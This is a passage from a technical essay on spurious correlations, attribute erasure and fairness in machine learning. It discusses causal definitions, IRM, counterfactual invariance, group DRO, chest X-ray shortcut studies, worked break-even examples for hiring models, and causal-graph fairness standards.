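Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. A correlation is a reason to look closer, and the correlations to remove are those for which a plausible causal account implies that the label should not depend on the feature. For example, the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acted in the film. Under the checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), developers should likewise use clinical expertise to flag variables that may occur alongside an outcome but could not plausibly cause it, such as an instrument that surgeons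 use mainly for certain procedures.

There is also a practical argument for the causal approach. Eisenstein argues that non-causal correlations are unlikely to last, since people's opinion of pizza varies from place to place far more than the meaning of "delicious" does. If so, the causal definition and the one based on generalizability will often label the same correlations spurious, though not in the case of tides and moonlight, whose correlation is stable but not causal.

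The text determines the label in the restaurant reviews, but in the biographies the profession came first. Rewriting a nurse's biography to describe a surgeon's career would not make the nurse a surgeon, so every word would be spurious by Eisenstein's original test. When the label causes the text, Eisenstein reverses the test and asks which parts of the text would change if the label did. A nurse who became a surgeon would have different work experience to describe but probably the same pronouns. The pronouns therefore count as spurious even if gender influenced the original choice of career, whereas the statistical definition implies that in that case they are not.

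### Attempts to measure spuriousness

Some researchers have tried to measure spuriousness before training a model. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) divides the information that two features give about a label into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what either could provide, and what only the two together provide. For Waterbirds, where the features are the bird and the background, it measures spuriousness as the information that only the background provides.

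This measure was 0.167 for the original photographs and fell to 0.0001 when the researchers balanced the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier's accuracy on its worst group rose from 29.75% to 86.60%, so the measure tracked a real problem. But by the same estimates, the birds in the original photographs provided almost no information of their own, less than 0.000001. This is hard to believe, because people can sort the pictures by looking at the bird. The method probably loses much of the detail when it groups images into clusters before measuring them. The researchers warn that small changes to a dataset can greatly alter the results.

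Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the same paper, introduce a measure that they chose by trying several candidates on simple examples and counterexamples. Across six datasets, it agreed with measures of model performance such as worst-group accuracy. The user still has to divide the features into "core" and "spurious" beforehand, which is not always straightforward, according to the 2024 version. If someone entered gender as the spurious feature and the rest of the biography as the core, the method could estimate how much gender adds.

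Other definitions leave the same choice to the user. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and a "spurious attribute", which is close to circular. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) measures the strongest dependence between any class and a spurious feature, but someone must name the feature first. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures how far a trained model has learned the spurious part of its input, but the researchers must also specify that part first.

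Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, do without a list of spurious features. They use two probabilities:

- **Necessity** is the probability that an example would lose its label if someone replaced the feature.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that adding the feature to an example with a different label would give it the label in question.

Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus sufficiency. The title "Titanic" in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, while the word "not" is often necessary for the right label but seldom sufficient. Both are spurious by this definition. Joshi and colleagues admit that almost every feature of language may be spurious, since context can change its effect. Users therefore have to decide how much spuriousness to tolerate, and they need domain knowledge or experiments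 to estimate the probabilities.

Joshi and colleagues found that removing a spurious feature from a model's representations works well when the feature is irrelevant, but significantly hurts performance when it is necessary.

Automated searches run into the same difficulty. *UNMASK* (2026) searches a classifier's training texts for patterns and keeps those that meet user-set thresholds for statistical significance, strength of association with a label, and frequency. The paper warns that these candidates can include coincidences and patterns that belong to the definition of a label. A significance test can remove many of the coincidences, but a defining phrase such as "registered nurse" would pass it easily.

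A correlation can also be spurious with respect to the attribute to be erased. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious for a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. The paper finds that accurate linear probes often rely heavily on such features. A probe for gender in the biographies could use signs of nursing to predict that someone is a woman. An eraser fitted to the same labels may remove information about nursing along with gender.

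## Naming the population in which the model will be used

Any correlation fails to hold in some conceivable population, so the claim that a correlation "does not generalize" is incomplete until someone names the population. For a developer, the relevant population is the deployment distribution, which covers the people the model will be used on and the conditions of that use. For a hiring model, this might be next year's applicants to one group of hospitals. Whether erasing a group attribute raises or lowers accuracy depends on how well the attribute predicts the label among those applicants.

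### A break-even calculation

Suppose that half the people in a training set have a positive label. A group attribute agrees with the label 85% of the time. A second cue, such as a skills test, agrees with it 75% of the time, in training and everywhere else. Both are equally reliable for positive and negative labels, and they make their mistakes independently. Out of 10,000 people:

| Which one agrees with the label | People |
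|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 |
| Only the attribute | 2,125 |
| Only the cue | 1,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

When the attribute and the cue disagree, the attribute is right for 2,125 of 3,250 people, or 65%. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the attribute and ignores the cue. This rule is right as often as the attribute is in the population where the model is used. If someone erases the attribute and retrains the model, the new rule follows the cue and is right 75% of the time in any population.

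| Attribute's agreement in use | Accuracy with the attribute | Accuracy after erasure | Effect of erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 75% | Loses 10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | None |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | Gains 25 points |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | Gains 65 points |

The break-even point is 75%, the accuracy of the cue. A developer who is unsure about the deployment distribution can weight the possible cases by their probability. Suppose agreement will either stay at 85% or fall to 50%. Erasure loses 10 points of accuracy in the first case and gains 25 in the second, so it raises expected accuracy unless the chance of the first case is above about 71% (0.71 × 10 ≈ 0.29 × 25).

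The first row of the table corresponds to a more general result. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove fundamental limits on methods of this kind when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A rule that may use the attribute can always ignore it, so removing the attribute can't improve the best achievable accuracy on such data.

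The calculation makes erasure look better than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that the eraser leaves the cue intact. The attribute and the cue agree for 67.5% of the people in training, because both are linked to the label, so an eraser could also remove part of the cue. Second, in the last row, a developer who had labeled records from the deployment population could do better than erasing by predicting the opposite of what the attribute suggests, which would be right 90% of the time. Erasure is most useful to someone who expects the correlation to change but doesn't know how.

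### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) tries to specify which changes a model should withstand. It starts from training data collected in several environments, such as different countries or years, and assumes that the average label, given its direct causes, is the same in every environment. Almost everything else may change, including how common the causes are, what effects the label has and, within limits, how much random noise the label contains.

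In their first example, a cause X₁ determines the label Y, apart from some noise, and Y determines an effect X₂. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best weight for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments, but from X₂ alone it is 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. The relationship with X₂ therefore depends on the environment, though the difference here is small. In a new environment where something else sets X₂ to a million, a rule that relied on X₂ would fail badly.

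Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features Φ on which a single classifier w is the best choice in every training environment at once:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w also minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each environment e.

Rᵉ is the model's average error in environment e. That condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty whenever rescaling the model's output would reduce the error in any environment.

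The main experiment happens to use the same numbers as the break-even example. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

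| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Making the images grey erases colour completely, and a model trained on the grey images scored six points higher than IRM in the test. IRM's advantage is that it requires only a label for each image's environment, so nobody has to identify colour as the problem beforehand.

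Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can identify spurious correlations only if they differ between the groups of data it compares. Two random halves of one dataset have roughly the same correlations, so comparing them doesn't show which are spurious, and splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. If gender predicts nursing equally well in every country sampled, IRM has no basis for discarding gender, even if the developer objects to using it.

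Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over to new environments for linear models, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear ones. For BERT's 768-dimensional representations and features that keep half of those dimensions, the proof requires more than 386 environments, though two were often enough in their experiments.

### Counterfactual invariance

A developer who already knows which attribute should not matter can start from that attribute instead. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

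f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. For a biography, this means that the prediction would be the same if the person had been of another gender.

Veitch and colleagues allow one kind of change between training and use. The causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label stay fixed, while the non-causal link between Z and Y may become stronger, weaker or reversed. Such a link can come from a common cause or from how the data was selected. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only if they are excellent. Genre will then predict ratings in the dataset even if it doesn't among all films.

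Nobody can observe the same biography written for a person of another gender, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. If the label shapes the text, as a profession shapes a biography, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z among people with the same label. If the text determines the label, and the label and Z are correlated because of a common cause, the predictions must be independent of Z across the whole population. Training then penalizes violations of the appropriate condition. Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

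Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. The researchers tested both penalties on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, where a review's sentiment should not affect the prediction. In one task, the model had to predict whether readers found a review helpful, which depends on the text. Sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time in training. When the researchers raised that to 80% in the test data, an ordinary model did worse than chance. The matching penalty made models more robust but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. In the other task, the model had to predict whether the product carried the tag "Clothing", which influences the text, and the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped sentiment words.

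Under further assumptions about the causal structure, the invariant model with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error of any invariant model in every permitted population. A model that uses Z may still be more accurate in the population where the developer works. The guarantee no longer holds if the label frequencies change, for example if a recruiter whose applicants are mostly nurses uses a classifier trained on biographies from the whole web. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious in each application.

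### Hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to tell blond hair from dark in photographs from the CelebA dataset. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. Blond men, one of these groups, appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or 0.85%. To cover a wide range of populations, the researchers defined their target as any mixture of the four groups, in any proportions. A model's worst result over all such mixtures is its result on its worst group, so their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), trains the model to reduce the error of whichever group currently has the highest.

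| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, default settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With default settings, both methods classified almost every training photograph correctly, so group DRO had almost no training errors left to reduce. It helped only when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) confirms that blond men are the group standard training fails on.

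The version with the strong penalty is 1.3 points less accurate on the original mix of celebrities. By these figures, it would become more accurate overall once blond men made up roughly 4% of the photographs, if the other three groups kept their relative sizes. Guarding against the correlation would therefore slightly reduce accuracy on an archive of similar celebrity pictures but greatly increase it on photographs from a men's hairdresser.

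Naming the groups in a population does not describe how the make-up of each group might change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group in three image benchmarks, including CelebA. For Waterbirds, this meant changing which species the group contained. Several methods that had done well on the original benchmarks became much less accurate. One of them, PDE, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on one of the original datasets, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after such a change.

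### Chest X-rays and hospital markers

In medicine, researchers have tested models at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from Indiana University's network.

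They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together produced these results:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
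| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. One clue, which Bell and Wang also discuss, was a metal token that technicians place on the patient in slightly different positions at different hospitals.

Zech and colleagues checked that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by building training sets that differed only in those rates. When pneumonia was equally common at the two hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, the model did better on the combined images but not in Indiana.

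The model did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital where it had trained, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that it failed at a new hospital. The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The mistake was to test on the two training hospitals' patients combined, a population that no doctor sees. A doctor at Mount Sinai has to tell which patients there have pneumonia, and the hospital marker does not help because every patient there has the marker.

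### Chest X-rays and demographic shortcuts

Race, age and sex are harder cases because they vary within every hospital and may be related to disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared how often the models missed illness in different groups. In Boston, this rate differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups, and methods that discourage the use of demographic information could close gaps between groups with little loss of overall performance.

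Those improvements often did not carry over. Overall performance in Boston predicted performance elsewhere well, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. For 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another test, a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly labelled sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate at Stanford. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

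Yang and colleagues then asked which model a developer should choose with data from only one hospital. Choosing the model whose representations contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps in error rates between groups at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original one. DANN, which trains a network so that a second network can't recover the group from its vectors, had the smallest average gap at new sites of the six training methods. These results are the best evidence here for removing demographic information when the future population is unknown. However, they concern only equal error rates, and on some tasks the models with smaller gaps did worse on other clinical measures, such as how well their predicted probabilities matched actual rates of illness in each group.

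It is also unclear how far these models depend on demographics. Yang and colleagues found that models encoding more demographic information had larger gaps, but a model can encode an attribute without using it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites Glocker and colleagues, who found that diagnostic models encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that any racial shortcut was minor. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) notes that earlier audits did not examine whether a disease prediction that uses demographics reflects a shortcut or shared biology.

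Whether a correlation will hold at a new hospital depends partly on what causes it. Sex directly affects breast cancer risk, so that correlation should hold almost anywhere. Race may be linked to disease through poverty, and Yang and colleagues note that such a link can vary between places and over time. They leave it to those who deploy a model to decide whether it should use race as a proxy for such causes.

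### A forecast or a wish

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past. This is a forecast that later data can prove wrong. A developer may instead remove a correlation that will almost certainly persist, on the grounds that it should not persist or that decisions should not rely on it. Those grounds need a moral or legal defence, and better data about the population cannot refute them.

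Checking that a model no longer depends on an attribute is easy to confuse with estimating its accuracy in use, because the same test set can serve both purposes. In the break-even example, a developer could build test data in which the attribute agrees with the label half the time, and report that erasure raised accuracy by 25 points. If the attribute still agrees with the label for 85% of real applicants, the employer will see accuracy fall by 10 points. The developer might prefer a world that matches the balanced test set, and the set can be a reasonable way to check that the model no longer depends on the attribute, but it does not estimate accuracy in use.

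A developer with such a reason should state it along with the forecast. For the biographies, the statement might be: "We expect women to remain far more likely than men to be nurses. We are removing gender anyway because we do not want it to affect whom recruiters contact, and we expect this to lower accuracy by two points." Readers can then dispute the forecast, the reason and the expected loss of accuracy separately.

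### Models that change the population

Forecasts and wishes about the population both become more complicated when the model's decisions affect who is in it later. For example, the classifier in *Bias in Bios* recognises female surgeons less often than male ones. If the surgeons it recognises become the next round's candidates and its recognition rates stay the same, the share of women falls from 14.6% to 7.2% in three rounds. A developer who then checked the correlation between being a man and being a surgeon would find it stronger than before, partly because of the model, and might conclude that using it had been justified.

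Medical records can drift in the same way. If doctors rely on a model that misses a disease more often in women, fewer women are diagnosed, and the next training set understates how common the disease is among them. The invariance methods offer limited protection. Veitch and colleagues hold label frequencies fixed, and IRM assumes that the label depends on its causes as before, but a hiring model can change both how many people become surgeons and how they become surgeons.

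The developer therefore needs two forecasts of the population, one if the model uses the attribute and one if it does not. It also helps to let people make a random sample of decisions without seeing the model's output, because the model will have less influence on the later records of those decisions.

### From a named population to a review date

Someone deciding whether to erase an attribute can proceed as follows.

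1. **Name the population.** State who the people are, where and when the model will meet them, and what decision it will inform. "Patients who have a chest X-ray at this hospital in 2027" is specific enough to check, while "real-world patients" is not. If the aim is to change a correlation that will persist, say so here.

2. **Estimate the correlation there.** Use recent labeled records from that population, because public datasets can differ from it considerably. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most patients in the Spanish dataset PadChest were over 65, whereas patients between 40 and 65 dominated two American ones. The necessary labels may not exist. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), which applies LEACE to chest X-ray models, had race labels for only one of its two datasets. The sample also has to be large enough.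 With a break-even point of 75%, an estimate of 80% from 400 people has a margin of about 4 points and favours keeping the attribute, if accuracy is the only concern. The same estimate from 100 people has a margin of about 8 points and doesn't settle the matter.

3. **Test nearby alternatives.** Compare the models with and without erasure as the correlation becomes somewhat weaker or stronger, as the sizes of the groups change and as the make-up of each group changes. Where there are data from several sites, leave out each site in turn and test on it. Report accuracy and error rates for every group, and the point at which the better choice changes.

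4. **Set a date for review.** Yang and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of a deployed model's performance, both overall and for each group. Choose a date for repeating the estimate in step 2, and agree in advance on what would bring it forward, such as a new hospital, a change in who applies, or a correlation that has crossed the break-even point.

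## Which group differences a decision may use

An employer may have good evidence that gender will predict job performance among next year's applicants and still decline to use gender in hiring. People who agree with that choice often disagree about whether the employer should also disregard facts, such as a degree or a career break, that are more common among one gender.

### A causal graph of hiring

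A causal graph has an arrow wherever one fact affects another. In this example, a model scores applicants for an engineering job:

```
gender ───────────────────────► score
gender ───► field of study ───► score
gender ───► career gap ───────► score
            field of study ───► job performance
            career gap ───────► job performance
```

The top arrow covers every use of gender that bypasses the other two facts, including a guess based on a first name or a pronoun.

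Suppose a model scores job applicants, half of whom are women. On average, the women have taken 4 engineering courses and spent 3 years out of work, while the men have taken 6 courses and spent 1 year out. The score starts at 50, adds 2 points per course and subtracts 1 point per year out of work, because both affect how well people do the job. It also subtracts 5 points from women, because the model learned from records in which managers rated women lower for the same work. The average woman scores 50 and the average man 61. Of the 11-point difference, 5 points come directly from gender, 4 through engineering courses and 2 through years out of work.

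Cutting an arrow means calculating the score as if that effect did not exist. The two arrows into job performance describe the work itself, and none of the standards below cuts them.

### Ignoring gender

The simplest standard keeps gender out of the decision. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) calls this fairness through unawareness and defines it as not explicitly using protected attributes in a prediction. The main argument for it is that applicants aren't responsible for their group's average. The standard is also easy to check, and a prejudiced manager can't act on something the application doesn't reveal. The same paper cites evidence that blind decisions can work for some tasks, but also that race-blind policies are less efficient in the long run than race-conscious ones.

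In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) object that other data often reveal a deleted attribute. For example, deleting "interested in men" from a man's Facebook profile does little to hide his sexual orientation, because his friendships can reveal it.

Their other objection is that blindness to group membership can lead an employer to misread qualifications. Suppose that the most talented students in a minority group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse holds in the rest of the population. A firm that ignores group membership and looks for talent among people who studied economics will pick the wrong members of the minority, even if it hires from both groups at equal rates.

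Dwork and colleagues propose instead that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y for this job, from 0 to 1, and M(x) gives x's chances of each outcome. D measures how far apart the two applicants' chances are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. Judging the distance may require knowing their groups, as it does for the economics graduates. Most of the moral choice is therefore in choosing d, and Dwork and colleagues want d to be public and open to dispute. They also say that one of the most challenging parts of their proposal is justifying the assumption that such a measure is available.

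### Allowing differences in qualifications

Another standard permits any difference between groups that legitimate qualifications explain. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) lists reward, the principle that people who contribute more may receive more, among the classic ideas of fairness. In the graph, courses and career gaps both affect performance, so the decision may use both, and only the direct arrow must be removed. This standard protects applicants who did the extra courses, and it does not require an employer to make up for choices and pressures that came long before the application.

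The standard example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but within departments women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presents the view that an effect of gender through choice of department is not unfair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the general rule that gender may affect a decision only through a "resolving variable". This is a variable that gender influences in a way people accept as nondiscriminatory, but the rule doesn't identify which variables meet that definition.

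It also matters whether the records measure the qualification. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) distinguishes what a decision-maker wants to know, such as ability, from what is in the data, such as a degree or a rating. Under one worldview, "what you see is what you get", the two are essentially the same. Under another, "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so any difference in the records comes from somewhere else. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses arrests as an example. If the police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high, and a model trained on the records will probably discriminate. The true rate is usually impossible to measure, so people have to make an assumption about it.

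An employer who took the managers' ratings at face value would assume that the 5 points women directly lose reflect a real difference in performance. The employer could test that assumption by comparing the ratings with the marks managers gave to work without names on it. Nobody disputes that the women in the example have taken fewer courses, but people disagree about why.

### Blocking the unfair paths

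Some standards therefore ask how gender brought a difference about. The strictest is counterfactual fairness, from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). For an applicant with record x and gender a, it requires

P(score(a) = s | x, a) = P(score(a′) = s | x, a)

for every score s and every other gender a′. Here score(a′) is the score this applicant would have received if their gender had been a′. The counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues study changes gender and holds all else fixed. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever gender would have affected, including courses and career gaps.

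The average woman in the example would have taken 6 courses and spent 1 year out of work if she had been a man, so a counterfactually fair model must give her the same score as the average man. It may use her courses only as evidence about traits that gender did not affect, such as how much more engineering she took than other women. The argument for this standard is that nobody should lose a job because of their gender, even indirectly.

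Path-specific versions change gender only along the paths judged unfair. The calculation in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) goes through the graph in causal order, passing on the changed gender along those paths and the real gender along all others. Suppose the employer accepts the path through field of study but considers the path through career gaps unfair, because women do more of the childcare. The average woman keeps her 4 courses, her gap becomes 1 year and the direct penalty disappears, so her score rises from 50 to 57.

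*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) makes this kind of correction to the variables that lie along unfair paths. An employer could also ignore career gaps, which would help men with long gaps as well, but the score would lose some information about performance. Both approaches require someone to draw the graph and justify calling each path fair or unfair, and two people with the same data can draw different graphs or judge the paths differently.

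### Using gender to reduce disadvantage

The remaining standard keeps gender available and uses it to help the group that is worse off. Ekstrand and colleagues call this idea compensation, which means giving extra consideration to people who faced greater burdens. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar philosophy behind affirmative action, in which measured qualifications may understate the potential of people who lacked equal access to the resources to develop it. On this view, it can be more accurate to compare the strongest members of a disadvantaged group with the strongest members of the other group, even if their records differ.

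Critics reply that the burden falls on individual applicants who did nothing wrong. Dwork and colleagues also warn that an employer could equalize selection rates by picking unqualified members of a group, then cite their failures as a reason to stop hiring from it. Their version of affirmative action guards against this by matching members of the group with people outside it who are as similar as equal selection rates allow, and giving both the same chances.

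Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that an employer who wants equal outcomes is better off using the protected attribute openly. They studied methods that use the attribute during training to make outcomes more equal but produce a model that doesn't take it as an input. These methods generally lost more accuracy than necessary for a given amount of parity.

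### Which arrows an eraser cuts

A classifier trained on LEACE's output also matches that description, since LEACE needs the gender labels only during fitting. LEACE removes whatever covaries with the labels and does not distinguish one path from another.

| Standard | Arrows cut | Points by which women still trail | Can linear erasure do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gender | Gender → score, if no proxies remain | 6 | No, it removes more |
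| Allow qualifications | Gender → score, including through proxies | 6 | No, it also removes average differences in courses and gaps |
| Block unfair paths (here, career gaps) | Gender → score and gender → career gap | 4 | Only if the data keep career gaps separate from everything else |
| Counterfactual fairness | All three arrows that leave gender | 0 | On average, for linear scores |
| Use gender to reduce disadvantage | None, as the employer adds an adjustment | The employer's choice | No, it removes the information the adjustment needs |

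An employer with a spreadsheet could adjust the column for career gaps without changing the one for courses, but a language model's vector mixes gaps and courses with everything else in the application.

Erasure's effect on individual applicants depends on what else the vector contains. If it includes a reliable clue to gender, such as a pronoun, LEACE subtracts from each person's vector the difference between their group's average and the overall average of 5 courses and 2 years out of work. A woman with 6 courses and a 1-year gap is then represented as having 7 courses and no gap, while a man with the same record is represented as having 5 courses and a 2-year gap. With the original weights for courses and gaps, she scores 64 and he scores 58.

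In this simple example, the result matches counterfactual fairness, because each person's distance from their group's average is the part of the record that gender did not cause. This holds only if the graph is right. If women and men also differed because of where the employer had advertised, LEACE would remove that difference too, even though gender did not cause it.

Suppose the vector contains only courses and career gaps. A linear score gives some weight a to each course and b to each year out of work. Erasure makes the two groups' average scores equal, so 4a + 3b = 6a + b, which means a = b. If the new model gives engineering courses a positive weight, it has to give years out of work the same weight. Someone with eight courses and no gap then gets the same score as someone with no courses and an eight-year gap.

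In the methods they studied, Lipton and colleagues found that a supposedly blind model indirectly treats groups differently when other features correlate with the attribute. When those features reveal the attribute only in part, the model also discriminates among members of the same group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example from computer science. Such a model can reach parity by favouring people in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in machine learning. This disadvantages women in machine learning and weakens the incentive for women to enter male-dominated fields.

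Real vectors contain far more than two facts. BERT's vectors for the biographies are probably closer to the example with the pronoun, because a linear probe can predict gender from them almost perfectly.

### Whether gender can change on its own

Counterfactual standards assume it makes sense to ask what a woman's record would have been if she had been a man. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that the causal graphs used to answer such questions misdescribe what sex is.

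They object to modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without altering the rest of the graph. They compare sex with being Catholic. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is. If every Catholic gave them up, "Catholic" would no longer refer to the same thing, and there would be no reason to expect being Catholic to have the same effects. In the same way, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. A graph that shows choice of department as a separate effect of sex therefore treats part of the category as one of its consequences.

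Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument, using attached earlobes as an example. Rejecting applicants because they have attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the sense that concerns the law. It would become discrimination in that sense if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as inferior. The wrong represented by the direct arrow therefore depends on the social patterns represented by the indirect arrows, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that separating direct from indirect effects has little moral basis.

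The objection is not a practical one. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* makes a related case about race that does not rest on the difficulty of changing someone's race in an experiment. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

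Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many tests don't change race itself. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only a signal of race when they sent employers similar résumés with names that readers associate with Black or white applicants. The names affected who got a call back. Such a test works even if race is a social construct, just as lending a commoner a royal cape would show whether people defer to royalty. Swapping the pronouns in a biography is a similar test for gender.

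Weinberger also describes where this approach fails. Academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, keeping the words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton and wondered why he smiled so much. A fair test might also have to change the smiling, then the tone of voice, and so on, with no clear place to stop. A test that holds qualifications fixed also relies on what Weinberger calls a substantive normative assumption, that an employer may use them.

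In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues think this reply doesn't go far enough and build the social account of gender into the model. They treat gender as a summary of lower-level facts, such as name, pronouns, clothing and attendance at a women's college. Explanations at both levels can be correct, just as a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. In their model, changing someone's gender means changing some of the facts that make it up, and the researcher has to list which ones. Listing them makes disagreements precise, but the paper leaves open which changes matter morally.

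These replies make a good case for testing the direct arrow where the employer sees only a document. They give much less support to the kind of claim counterfactual fairness relies on, such as that a particular woman would have taken two more engineering courses as a man. Bernstein argues in *Social Dependence* that a woman's claim that a meeting would have gone more smoothly for her as a man can be true and informative, even if her being a man is impossible. This argument makes the question about courses meaningful, but we can't work out the number of courses from it.

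LEACE is calculated only from covariances, so the objection does not affect the calculation. But the objection does count against describing an erased vector as the applicant with her gender removed.

### Where the standards part

Much of the disagreement is about whether qualifications are products of injustice, and whether that is this employer's concern. Evidence can help with the historical question, for example by showing whether schools discouraged girls from engineering. But two employers could accept the same history and still differ. One might hire on current skills because a bridge needs an engineer who can do the calculations now. The other might object that this rewards an advantage men should never have had, and offer training to applicants with less experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal theorist Khaitan holds that the overall point of discrimination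 law is to reduce gaps in advantage between social groups, by placing duties on employers and others that do not burden them unduly.

The other disagreement is about whether classifying people by gender or race is wrong in itself or only because of its effects. Legal scholars call the first position anticlassification and the second antisubordination. Under anticlassification, giving women 6 extra points is wrong even if it offsets a real disadvantage, because doing so judges individuals by their group. Under antisubordination, a practice is wrong if it keeps a group in a lower position, so the extra points can be acceptable, and a rule that never mentions gender can be wrong if it shuts most women out.

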